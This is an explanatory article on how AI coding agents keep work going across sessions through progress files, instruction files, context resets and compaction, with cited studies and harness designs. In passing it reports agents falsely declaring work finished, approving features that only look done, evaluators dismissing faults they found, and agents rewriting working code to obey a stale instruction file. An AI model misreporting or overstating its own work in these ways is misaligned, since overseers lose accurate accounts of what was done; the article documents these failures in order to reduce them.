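# How AI agents carry work across sessions: progress files, context compaction and memory tools

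## Why agents lose their state between sessions

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps by calling tools. It runs commands, reads and edits files or searches the web, and uses the results to choose its next step. Training sets the model's weights, and they don't change while the agent runs, so anything the model knows about a particular project has to reach it as text. A new session starts without the text from the previous one unless the system saved that text and loads it again.

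### Tokens, the context window and the agent loop

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) use a figure of about 1.33 tokens per English word, which puts *The Great Gatsby* at roughly 64,000 tokens and *War and Peace* at 753,000. A model's context window is the amount of text, measured in tokens, that it can take into account at one time. The recent models listed in the paper have windows of 200,000 to just over a million tokens.

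The program around the model is the harness, or scaffold. It runs a simple loop:

1. The harness sends the model its standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's task.
2. The model replies, usually with a request to call a tool, such as reading a file.
3. The harness runs the tool and appends the request and its result to the conversation.
4. The harness sends the whole conversation back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model answers without calling a tool.

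The conversation can grow quickly. In *Context engineering*, a developer guide from the AI company Anthropic, Isabella He (2026) ran an agent that had to compare eight long review documents on organisms used in ageing research. The first call to the model contained 1,058 tokens. The context reached 166,043 tokens after the agent had read four documents, and 335,279 by the fifth and last call. On a model with a 200,000-token window, the fourth call would have failed and the task would have stopped halfway.

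A session is a stretch of work that begins without the earlier conversation in the context window. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the word differently, to mean the stored log of everything that happened, which sits outside the window. The agent in the ageing example wrote two notes on its findings, but the tool it used kept them for only one session. A second session would have started at about a thousand tokens again, with the instructions, the tools and the new task, but without the eight documents or the notes. The harness must supply anything else the new session needs or give the model a way to fetch it.

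### Four kinds of state

Most of what fills a context window is replaceable. In Isabella He's run, documents made up about 96% of the final context, and the agent could have read them again. The user's instructions took up about 357 tokens, or roughly 0.1%. They included a rule against starting the second batch of documents before recording a note on the first, which an agent in a later session could not have learned by rereading the documents.

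A project has four kinds of state, which differ in how much a newcomer can recover by inspecting the files. Suppose an agent is moving a web shop to a new database over several sessions.

Progress is what the agent has finished and what remains. An agent starting a new session can recover much of this from the code, the version history and the tests. The remaining work is harder to identify, because the plan may exist only in the user's original request, and a half-finished module can look complete.

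The agent also learns facts about its environment, such as the command that starts the test server or the payment service's limit of ten requests a minute. A later session can usually rediscover these by experiment, but doing so uses more tokens and sometimes repeats earlier accidents.

The reasons for past decisions are less likely to survive. The code contains the option the agent chose but seldom the ones it rejected. If the agent tried a faster import method, found that it corrupted dates and undid the change, the files contain no trace of the attempt, and the agent may well try it again in the next session. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of that model, that summaries made during long coding sessions can omit "details about why a fix failed".

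Constraints are instructions about how the agent must do the work or what it must not do, not what to build. If the user says in the first session to leave the customer table alone, the files won't show it, because an untouched table looks the same whether it is off limits or merely irrelevant. In *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly observe that in practical tasks, early exchanges introduce requirements that are "not explicitly restated by the environment" but that later decisions must still respect.

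Reasons and constraints from a conversation can be saved in the project's files, as code comments or a page of project rules, where any later session can find them. This only helps if someone writes them down and the agent reads them.

### The update-and-retrieve loop

All the methods for carrying state forward follow one pattern. Something saves information from a session, and something puts part of it into the window of a later one. He and colleagues, whose MemoryArena benchmark consists of sessions that depend on one another, write the pattern as two operations:

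M ← Update(M, trace)

m = Retrieve(M, task, history)

M is the whole memory, which starts empty. The trace is the record of what the agent did and observed during the session that just ended. In the next session, Retrieve takes the current task and the session's history so far, and returns m, the part of the memory that enters the context window. The model then chooses its next action based on the task, the history and m.

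In the simplest memory design, Update appends the full trace and Retrieve returns all of it. Any more selective design can lose information at either step. If Update drops a fact, no later search will find it. If Update keeps the fact but Retrieve does not return it, the session runs without it. Even a fact that reaches the context window is useless if the model fails to act on it. Losses at the Update step are the hardest to repair because, as Anthropic points out, it is difficult to know in advance which tokens later steps will need. Anthropic's remedy is to store the complete log outside the window, so that a bad choice about what to keep in the window can be reversed.

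Five mechanisms are in common use. A progress file is a file in the project that records what is done, what remains and what has failed. Compaction replaces the earlier conversation with a shorter version, usually a summary, so that the same run can continue. A memory tool lets the model read and write files that outlast the session, while retrieval memory is a store of past information from which a search step picks items. Assistants and coding products combine such methods into memory features of their own. The mechanisms divide the work of the loop differently:

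| Mechanism | Who writes | When | Where the information stays | Who decides what comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress file | The working model, on instructions from the harness or user | During the work and before the session ends | A file in the project | The harness or user, by telling the new session to read it |
| Compaction | A model, often the working one | When the context reaches a set size | In the window, in place of the older conversation | Nobody selects; the whole shorter version stays in view |
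| Memory tool | The working model | Whenever it calls the tool | Files outside the window | The working model, by opening files |
| Retrieval memory | A program or a separate model that extracts items | Typically after an exchange or a session | A searchable store | A search step that ranks items against the current task |
| Product memory | The product's software, the model or the user | During or between conversations | The user's account or project folder | Mostly the product, which inserts items into the context |

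Compaction fits the loop only if summarizing counts as the boundary between two sessions. The run continues, but the model no longer has the original conversation, much as it wouldn't in a new session.

### Why a larger window does not remove the problem

Even if context windows keep growing, an agent can't always keep everything by putting a project's whole history back into the window each time. A project can outgrow any fixed window, and three runs the size of the ageing review would overflow one of a million tokens. Cost becomes a problem long before that point.

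The harness sends the entire conversation again at every call. If each step adds d tokens, the model processes a total of d × n(n + 1)/2 input tokens over n steps, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the input. The five calls in the ageing run add up to just over a million input tokens, three times the size of the final context. At the $10 per million input tokens that OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Astra, that input would cost about $10, and every further call would add at least $3.35. Providers reduce this cost by storing text the model has already processed and billing it at separate rates.

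Long contexts also make each new token more expensive to produce. Belcak and colleagues measured three open-weight models on rented graphics processors and found that a generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one. In a standard model, the computation needed to process a prompt grows with the square of its length, because each token attends to all the tokens before it. When the research group Epoch AI timed actual systems, processing time grew quadratically for the GPT models it tested but almost linearly for Claude Sonnet.

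The other difficulty is that models may use information less well as the input grows, an effect called context rot. In 2025, Chroma's *Context Rot* reported that 18 models performed less reliably on longer inputs, even on simple tasks. Some of this has since improved quickly. In one common test, a model must retrieve eight pieces of information, or needles, hidden in a long text. *Claude Opus 4.6 targets research workflows with 1M-token context window* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 77% at 128,000 tokens in November 2025 but 26.3% at a million, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 76% three months later. By September 2026, OpenAI reported 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra on texts between 512,000 and a million tokens, against 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) thought that OpenAI might have solved one of the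 persistent problems of long context, which seems right for the recall of hidden items.

Models handle long contexts less well on tasks that require more than recall, though most available results predate GPT-6 Astra. In *ATLAS* (2026), which covers 26 models and lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lost 5 to 15 points between 128,000 tokens and a million, while the open model GLM-4.7 dropped from 30.1 to 5.8. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points across 26 models on questions about documents as the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, and most of the models invented more answers.

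Performance on long inputs depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the length of the text. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that several leading models had good baseline scores at 128,000 tokens and above, but every model's score fell sharply when the questions became harder. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to a reasoning depth of 16 and then declined, and Claude Opus 4.7 ended near chance at depth 22, even though the inputs fit well within both models' context windows. Deeper problems require more reasoning as well as more text, so this result doesn't show that length caused the decline. It does show that a model may fail to reason over text that fits in its window.

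There is also direct evidence that prompt length alone does little harm to a strong model. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes a test that lengthened puzzle prompts from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000 by adding other, unsolved puzzles. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The content of the added text may explain much of the disagreement. A model spreads a limited amount of attention over its input, and the share that falls on the relevant passage is

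a\* = e^(s\*) / (e^(s\*) + Σ e^(s_j)),

where s\* is the score of the relevant passage and the s_j are the scores of everything else. A thousand unrelated tokens with low scores barely change the sum. A few near-copies of the passage can halve a\*. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested this by asking small open models for a code number hidden in texts of equal length. With neutral filler, one 1.5-billion-parameter model answered at least 96% of the questions correctly at lengths up to 32,000 tokens. With filler in the same format as the hidden fact, some of it giving a different number for the same item, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. The task is artificial and the models are far smaller than those that run long projects, so the numbers will not transfer, though the mechanism may.

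If conflicting statements in the context make a model less reliable, agents are especially exposed, because a project's history contains many of them: old versions of a file, plans the user has since changed, explanations of a bug that turned out to be wrong. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in four large open models doing web research. As runs grew longer, the models increasingly gave up or gave wrong answers that they marked as uncertain, long before the context window was full. Hard questions produce long runs, which may explain some of this, but among runs of similar length, those with more failed attempts in the context generally ended this way more often. Telling the model to keep searching hardly helped. On one benchmark, GLM-4.7's rate of such endings fell only from 58.2% to 57.8%. The study left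 out closed models, which usually hide their reasoning, so it is unclear how far the newest ones behave the same way.

### What counts as reliable work over many sessions

Reliability can be measured in several ways, and a method may do well on one measure and poorly on another. He et al. use four measures on tasks made up of ordered subtasks, one per session. Full success is the share of tasks that the agent solves completely. In their shopping and travel tasks, the final purchase or plan must satisfy every requirement, while in their search and reasoning tasks, a correct answer to the last subtask is enough. The progress score is the share of subtasks completed, averaged over tasks. A softer version gives partial credit for the share of requirements met within each subtask. Success at the k-th subtask is the share of tasks in which the agent gets that subtask right.

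A ten-session project shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose each session has a 95% chance of success as long as the agent has what it needs. If the sessions are independent, the success rate is 95% at every session and the agent completes 95% of the subtasks on average, but it completes the whole project only 0.95^10, or about 60%, of the time. If each session can succeed only when all the earlier ones did, the agent still completes the whole project about 60% of the time. However, the success rate at the k-th session is now 0.95^k, which is 77% at the fifth session and 60% at the tenth, and the average share of completed subtasks falls to 76%. Only the success rate at each session and the average share of completed subtasks distinguish the two cases. A success rate that falls across sessions may also simply mean that later subtasks are harder, which can be tested by giving the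 agent all the earlier information and running the same subtasks again.

Evaluators need to measure separately whether an agent obeys constraints. The softer progress score covers requirements that belong to a subtask, such as a hotel's price or rating, but it may not cover a prohibition set in the first session that applies to all later ones. An agent could move the web shop's database over ten sessions without an error, yet alter the customer table in the seventh despite being told not to. It would still get full marks if the tests check only whether the shop works. To catch the violation, an evaluator has to check the table after every session, including sessions whose task didn't involve it.

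## Progress files and handover notes in coding harnesses

Coding agents have an advantage in carrying work across sessions because the code stays in files that any session can open, and the version-control program git keeps every saved change, or commit, with a short message. But a new session still lacks an account of how far the project has got and what to do next. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a software team that works in shifts, where each engineer arrives knowing nothing about the previous shift.

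Anthropic developed the harness in that post in response to failed runs. In those runs, Claude Opus 4.5 worked in a loop across several context windows, with compaction available and only a short request, such as to build a clone of the claude.ai chat site. The model did not produce an app of production quality. It tended to build everything at once and ran out of context in the middle of a feature. The next session then found half-written, undocumented code, had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the app to work again. Later in a project, a new session would see working features and declare the job finished. In the talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), of Anthropic's Applied AI team, describe another failure, in which the agent accepts a feature because it looks complete, such as a button with no working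 code behind it.

### The initializer and the coding agent

Anthropic's solution uses an initializer prompt for the first session and a coding prompt for every later one. In the first session, the agent prepares the project by creating a feature list, a start-up script, a progress log and a first git commit. The coding prompt instructs the agent to advance the project by one step in each later session and leave it in good order.

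The feature list expands the user's request into separate requirements that someone could check. For the claude.ai clone it had more than 200 entries, and every entry started out as failing. For the web shop that is moving to a new database, an entry in the file feature_list.json might look like this:

```json
{
  "category": "functional",
  "description": "A returning customer can see past orders",
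  "steps": [
    "Log in as the test customer",
    "Open the order history",
    "Check the date and total of order 1042"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

The agent can choose a small piece of work from the list each session, which counters its tendency to attempt everything at once. The list also defines the project as finished when no entry still has the value false, so the agent doesn't have to rely on a general impression. Anthropic's team chose JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than one in Markdown, a format for ordinary text. Prabaker and Wilson point out that using JSON doesn't stop an agent from making destructive edits.

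The start-up script, init.sh, spares later sessions from rediscovering the set-up:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
docker compose up -d new-db   # start the new database
npm run dev &                 # start the shop
sleep 5
npm run smoke-test            # log in, open one product page
```

The progress log, claude-progress.txt, is a running record that each session extends:

```text
Session 4
Done: order history now reads from the new database. Browser check OK.
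Tried: bulk import. It corrupted dates, so I went back to single rows.
Next: discount codes.
Reminder: leave the customer table alone (user, session 1).
```

The first commit shows which files the initializer added, and later commits build up a history that the agent can list with one command:

```text
a41f9c2  Read order history from the new database
7be03d1  Import orders row by row
19c55e0  Initial commit: feature list, init.sh, progress log
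```

Every later session then follows the same routine:

1. The agent checks which directory it is in and reads the progress log and the git history.
2. It runs the start-up script and a quick test, to make sure that the program it has inherited still works.
3. It picks one feature that does not yet pass.
4. It writes the code and tries the feature in a real browser, which it controls through an automation tool called Puppeteer.
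5. If the feature works, the agent changes its entry to passing, commits the code and updates the log.
6. If any features remain, the harness starts another session with an empty context window.

The browser check in step 4 is meant to stop the agent from marking untested features as done. A test of the database code alone could pass even if the order page stayed blank. Step 2 catches damage from earlier sessions before the agent builds on it. Anthropic also asks the agent to end each session with the code in a clean state, meaning that it has no major bugs and is orderly and documented well enough for a developer to begin the next feature without tidying up first.

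The feature list and the log record progress, and the script holds the most important facts about the environment. But the harness's instructions call for a log of what agents have done, so reasons and constraints, like the last line of the invented log, would appear only if the model happened to write them down or the user asked for them. The passing flags are only as reliable as the checks behind them, and an agent in a later session will usually accept a false flag as true.

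Wilson said that the initializer could list hundreds of features and force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. The list fixes the plan at the start, when the agent knows least about the project.

### The restart loop

A much simpler program can produce the same alternation of fresh sessions and saved files. Geoffrey Huntley published the "Ralph Wiggum" technique in July 2025, and by Wilson's recollection it became widely known around December. In its basic form, a script feeds the same prompt to a coding agent over and over. The prompt tells the agent to read the plan, do one task and record the result. In outline:

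```bash
for i in $(seq 1 50); do
  grep -q '"passes": false' feature_list.json || break
  coding-agent --new-session < prompt.md
done
```

The loop starts at most 50 sessions and stops early if no feature is still failing. Only the project's files carry work from one session to the next. According to the essay *Long-running Agents*, a developer can build a working agent like this in an evening with a script and a JSON file, and most of what Anthropic and Google have added makes the pattern recoverable, secure and observable at scale.

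A plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the same name but keeps a single session going and relies on compaction. When the model tries to stop, a hook (a small program that the harness runs at set moments) sends it back to the task until it reports that the job is complete or reaches a maximum number of rounds. A "Ralph loop" therefore may or may not give each task a fresh context window.

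### Context resets and "context anxiety"

A context reset clears the window and starts a fresh agent from a written handover, whereas compaction continues the same run from a summary. The new agent knows only what the handover and the project's files contain, so leaving something out does more harm than it would in compaction. But the agent starts with a nearly empty window, free of the old errors and abandoned plans that a summary may carry along. Resets also make the harness more complex, and each new agent uses time and tokens to catch up on the work.

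*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026), a post from Anthropic's Labs team, reports that some models show "context anxiety", meaning they begin to wrap up their work too early as they approach what they take to be the limit of their context. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this so strongly that compaction alone did not give good results on long tasks. The tendency could persist after compaction because the same conversation continued. Context resets removed it, so they became an essential part of the harness.

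Context resets were essential only briefly. Context anxiety largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, and Rajasekaran ran the agents in one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's post on its Managed Agents service also calls the resets "dead weight" on Opus 4.5. In their talk, however, Prabaker and Wilson attributed context anxiety to Opus 4.5 and said it disappeared with Opus 4.6. The two written accounts agree and are probably right, but none of the three sources gives a measured rate of context anxiety for any model. They show that a harness component can become obsolete within one model generation, but not how much work the resets saved while models needed them.

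Agents in Anthropic's newer harnesses still exchange plans and results through files on disk, even though their sessions are continuous. Prabaker recommended keeping a dated work log and an up-to-date description of the repository for work that people or other agents will resume later. The log should record what the agent tried, which bug turned up, what it did about the bug and whether that worked.

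### Planner, generator and evaluator

In the 2025 harness, the agent still judged its own work, and Rajasekaran found that agents confidently praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre. His later harness splits the work among three agents, each with its own prompt.

The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a specification of what the product should do. The specification leaves out most technical detail because an early technical mistake would carry over into everything built on it. The generator writes the code in sprints, one feature at a time. The evaluator clicks through the running program in a browser as a user would, inspects the database and grades the result. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a list of faults.

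Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agree on a sprint contract, a file that fixes what the generator will build and how the evaluator will verify it:

1. The generator proposes the work and the tests that would demonstrate success.
2. The evaluator objects to excessive scope, weak tests or missing edge cases.
3. The two revise the proposal until they agree.
4. The generator builds the feature, and the evaluator grades it against the contract.

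A contract can be very detailed; one for a game's level editor contained 27 criteria. Like a feature list, a contract defines "done" in writing before any code exists. With contracts, however, the plan develops sprint by sprint, and an agent that did not write the code decides whether the code passes.

The evaluator needed a lot of work before it was useful. Early versions found real faults, then dismissed them and approved the sprint. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read the logs for judgments he disagreed with and rewrote the prompt. The team also tried giving the evaluator the generator's full record of its work, but preferred a short structured handover because reading the generator's reasoning can give the evaluator the same misplaced confidence.

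He asked both the harness and a single agent to build a tool for making retro video games, using the same request. The single agent finished in 20 minutes and cost $9. Its program looked plausible, but the game did not respond to the keyboard. The harness took six hours and cost $200. Its planner expanded the request into 16 features over ten sprints, and the resulting game was playable, though it had rough physics and a wall the player couldn't jump over.

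Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the harness, which was slow and expensive. He first cut it radically, but he could not match the original performance or tell which parts had mattered, so he removed one component at a time instead. Opus 4.6 came out during this work and gave him another reason to simplify. He dropped the sprints, because the new model could build for longer without them, and moved the evaluator from every sprint to the end of the build. He kept the planner because the generator built a less ambitious product without it. Anthropic tested the simplified harness by having it build a music production program for the browser. The generator worked coherently for more than two hours, but the evaluator still found core functions missing. Users could not drag clips along the timeline, and the record button recorded nothing.

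| | Single agent | First harness | Simplified harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
| Product | Game maker | Game maker | Music program |
| Planner | No | Yes | Yes |
| Division of the work | None | Ten sprints | One continuous build |
| Separate evaluator | No | After every sprint | After the build, with rounds of repairs |
| Duration | 20 minutes | 6 hours | About 4 hours |
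| Cost | $9 | $200 | $124 |

These engineering reports cover a few runs, and the harness's developer was the main judge of quality. The game-maker comparison adds a planner, an evaluator and a far larger budget at once, and it does not show what the single agent would have achieved with another $191 of attempts. The drop from $200 to $124 is weak evidence about the simplified harness because the model and the product also changed. Wilson considered the full pattern suitable mainly for new projects unless a team customizes and tests it heavily, and Prabaker named no internal production tool that the harness had built from start to finish. The reports do support two narrower claims, that agents often misjudge their own work and that a separate agent that uses the program finds faults the builder missed.

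### Standing instruction files

Besides a progress log, which changes with every session, many projects keep a standing instruction file for whatever should apply to all sessions, such as build and test commands, coding conventions, and things the agent must not touch. The rule about the customer table would go here. The file is usually named AGENTS.md, a format that several companies' agents support, or CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code looks for. By October 2026, 26.3% of 22,854 popular and active open-source repositories had at least one of these files in their main folder, according to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026).

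The harness loads the file automatically, so the model doesn't have to look for it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes how this works in Claude Code. The harness puts a message before the user's task, containing a preamble and then the file's text. The preamble is an instruction to follow the text exactly and let it override the model's default behaviour. If there are several CLAUDE.md files (for the organization, the user and the project), Claude Code joins them.

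Instruction files can fail to load without warning. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that Claude Code, by default, reads AGENTS.md only when it finds no CLAUDE.md file. If a developer adds a private CLAUDE.local.md file to a project that relies on AGENTS.md, the shared instructions are switched off for that copy of the project. The rule about the customer table would then never reach the context window, even though it is still on disk.

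### Do instruction files improve the work?

The most thorough test so far suggests that instruction files usually don't make an agent better at solving programming tasks. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an established set of real bug reports from 11 popular Python projects. Those projects had no instruction files, so the agents generated them using the commands recommended for each agent. The team also built CTXBench, a set of 138 tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written their own instruction files.

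Four combinations of agent and model attempted each task once under each condition: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a small open model. A task counted as solved if all its tests passed. Averaged over the four, the files changed the results as follows, compared with no file:

| File and tasks | Change in success rate | p-value | Change in cost |
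|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model, SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| Written by the model, CTXBench | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Written by developers, CTXBench | +2.4% | 0.21 | up to +19% |

None of the changes in success is statistically significant. The developer-written files did significantly better than the model-written files (p = 0.038), which suggests that people add something a model can't produce by summarizing the repository. Cost clearly increased, at least for the model-written files.

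The agents' logs help explain the result. Nearly all the files written by three of the four models contained an overview of the repository, yet agents with a file took about as many steps to reach the code they needed to change as agents without one. They could find the code by searching, so the overview gave them little new information. GPT-5.1 mini also wasted steps looking for instruction files and rereading them, although their text was already in its context.

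The agents did follow the instructions. They used uv, a Python tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, and GPT-5.2 spent 14 to 22% more tokens on reasoning. The extra work cost money but didn't change whether the final tests passed. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that people should write down only what the repository doesn't already show, such as unusual conventions.

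In an earlier experiment, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*) had Codex recreate 124 small code changes from ten repositories, with and without the project's file. With the file, the median running time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds and the median number of output tokens from 2,925 to 2,440, but the median total of tokens, most of which are input, barely changed. The changes were no longer than 100 lines, the experiment covered a single agent, and the team did not test whether the code was correct. The two studies' results are compatible, because one agent can write less and finish a small job sooner while a different agent on larger tasks follows instructions in its file to do extra testing.

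*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) then tested two newer agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5, on real tasks from three Python projects. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without an AGENTS.md file and 55.6% with the full file in context. Codex passed 58.8% without the file and 56.9% with it. The experiment could easily have missed even a large effect, because it used only 15 tasks for one agent and 17 for the other. Khatri estimates that detecting a difference of ten points would take 120 to 200 tasks.

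Khatri's analysis of the near misses is more informative than the averages. In one task, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but its code reacted only after a request had failed. Other runs contained a faulty optimization or a check in the wrong place. These agents lacked the skill for the job, and no fact about the repository would have supplied it. A fact did help in one case, the compiler project opshin, whose AGENTS.md includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per run, down from 3.7, and finished about 23% sooner. Khatri found this pattern only after the experiment and in only one project, but it makes sense because the fact is quick to write down and would otherwise take an agent a long time to discover.

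Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*. They tested Claude Code with Opus 4.6 on 58 tasks that it solved only some of the time. The agent solved 50% without rules and 63.8% with rules that the team had selected for quality. It also solved 63.8% with rules drawn at random from other people's projects, so the improvement did not come from the information in the file. The team suspects that any set of rules makes the model work more carefully. Chance explains the improvement at least as well, because no single comparison with the baseline reached significance, and in the team's next experiment on 58 tasks, the agent solved 60.3% with no rules.

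The same study removed rules one by one from a set of 18. Performance fell when any of three rules was removed, all of them prohibitions. Leaving out the ban on refactoring unrelated code lowered the score by 20 points. Performance improved with the removal of any of four others, which were all positive instructions, such as following the code style. The pattern rests on seven rules and weakens under a stricter threshold, so it justifies testing prohibitions further but is not yet a guide to writing the file.

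All four experiments are limited as evidence about long projects, because each task fits into one session and begins from complete code. The agent can recover nearly everything it needs by looking at that code, so the experiments measure how much a note adds when little has been lost. None of them depends on information that the code may not show, such as a record of a failed import method or of a decision the user made three sessions ago.

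### When agents ignore the file, and when they follow it too well

Compliance with instruction files varies widely. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 instructions from public projects against commits that coding agents had made there. Mean compliance was 59.8%, but few instructions were near that average. Agents followed some every time and others never. This looks worse than the compliance Gloaguen and colleagues saw, probably because a request to use a certain tool is easier to follow than many of the rules in real projects.

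Developers often try to improve compliance by shortening the file or moving the important rules to the top. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested such measures in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of them with Sonnet 4.6. The file told the agent to begin every function with a certain comment, which it never did unprompted. Files of 25 and 500 lines worked about equally well. Neither the rule's position nor a second file contradicting the rule made a detectable difference.

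Compliance did fall during a session. The odds that the agent would include the comment dropped by about 5.6% on average with each additional function it wrote. Much of the decline came in the first three or four functions, and it varied between tasks. McMillan noticed the effect during the analysis and had not set out to test it. If the effect holds more generally, an agent may stop applying a rule later in a session even when the rule was in its context window at the start.

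Agents can also follow a file they should question. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another, as happens when a team changes its practice and forgets to update the file. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project. They followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

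Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two sources reach the model. The file arrives as an instruction and the code as tool output, which developers train models to rank lower so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of them. Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation and to report each conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and every test passed.

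In all 40 projects, though, the file was out of date, whereas during a migration it is the code that is out of date. If the web shop's file tells agents to use the new database while most of the code still uses the old one, the same sentence could lead an agent to write new code for the old database.

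## How context compaction works

Progress files and instruction files preserve only what someone has written into them. The rest of an agent's history, such as the commands it has run, the errors it has encountered and the user's remarks, exists only in the context window. A long run eventually fills the window, and compaction lets the run continue.

### One compaction from start to finish

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe the procedure using the source code of OpenAI's Codex. They report that Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source agent OpenCode run essentially the same loop. One compaction goes as follows:

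1. Before each call to the model, the harness compares the size of the conversation with a threshold. The threshold lies below the window's limit, because the whole conversation and the new summary still have to fit.
2. Once the conversation passes the threshold, the harness sends it to a model with an instruction to summarize it.
3. The model writes the summary. In Codex the working model does this itself, which makes it self-summarization.
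4. The harness removes the old conversation and builds a new window from the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the summary. Some products add recent messages, files or the agent's task list.
5. The agent resumes work. At the next compaction, the model summarizes the earlier summary along with everything that has happened since.

Because of step 5, a detail that one summary omits is normally missing from all later ones. The harness could avoid this by summarizing the full history each time. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 costs $8 for the input and $5 for the output. Writing the summary takes about 26 minutes at the model's usual speed. An agent that did this for every user request would be very slow and expensive, so most products carry the summary forward, even when they keep the full history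 in storage.

### What the summary contains

A prompt tells the model what to put in the summary. The programmer badlogic (2025), in *Context Compaction Research*, collected the prompts of several coding agents, taking those of Codex and OpenCode from the source code and that of Claude Code from a Reddit post, which may be incomplete. Anthropic's *Compaction* gives the default prompt for developers who use Claude through its programming interface (API). The four prompts cover the four kinds of project state unevenly:

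| Prompt | Progress | Facts about the environment | Reasons | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Current progress and next steps | Critical data, examples and references | Key decisions, without the reasons | Constraints and user preferences |
| OpenCode | Past, current and next work | Files the agent is changing | Technical decisions and the reasons for them | Requests, constraints and preferences that should persist |
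| Claude Code | Past, current and next work | Files involved | Not mentioned | Key requests or constraints |
| Claude API | State and next steps | "Learnings" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

None of the prompts mentions failed attempts. For the web shop, a summary could cover every item in the Codex prompt and still look like this:

```text
Progress: Order history reads from the new database. Discount codes half done.
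Decision: Import orders row by row.
Constraint: Leave the customer table alone.
Next: Finish discounts.ts, then run the browser test.
Data: The payment service allows ten requests a minute.
```

The summary leaves out that the bulk import corrupted dates, so the agent may try it again.

Developers can write their own compaction prompt for the Claude API, but it replaces the default completely. In the developer guide with the ageing-research agent, Isabella He suggests a prompt that tells the model to preserve every lifespan figure and effect size, and to note which documents it has read. Such a prompt only works if the developer knows in advance which details will matter.

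A developer can read Anthropic's summaries and see what is missing. OpenAI's server-side compaction returns an encrypted item that carries state and reasoning forward. People can't interpret this item, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it includes the rule about the customer table.

### Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode compared

The three coding agents differ mostly in what they do before summarizing and what they add alongside the summary. The table combines Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code with the two studies of source code. Some details for Codex and OpenCode date from December 2025.

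| | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | Near the limit, at a point that depends on the model and settings | A token threshold that varies by model | The window size minus the space reserved for output |
| Cheaper step first | Shortens large tool outputs | None | Can delete old tool outputs |
| Placed beside the summary | Recently changed files and most of the start-up instructions | Up to 20,000 tokens of recent user messages | After automatic compaction, a message telling the agent to continue |
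| User's options | Start it early, name a focus, summarize only part, move the threshold | Start it early | Start it early, switch off the automatic version |

The material kept alongside the summary is valuable because a program selects it by fixed rules, so keeping it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. In Codex, a constraint that the user typed recently stays in the context window word for word. Once the user has written more than 20,000 tokens after it, the constraint is kept only if the summary includes it.

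Right after a compaction, Claude Code re-reads up to five of the most recently modified files that the agent has read or edited. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, Claude Code restores only its path. It also keeps the agent's to-do list, according to Decode Claude's *Inside Claude Code's Compaction System*.

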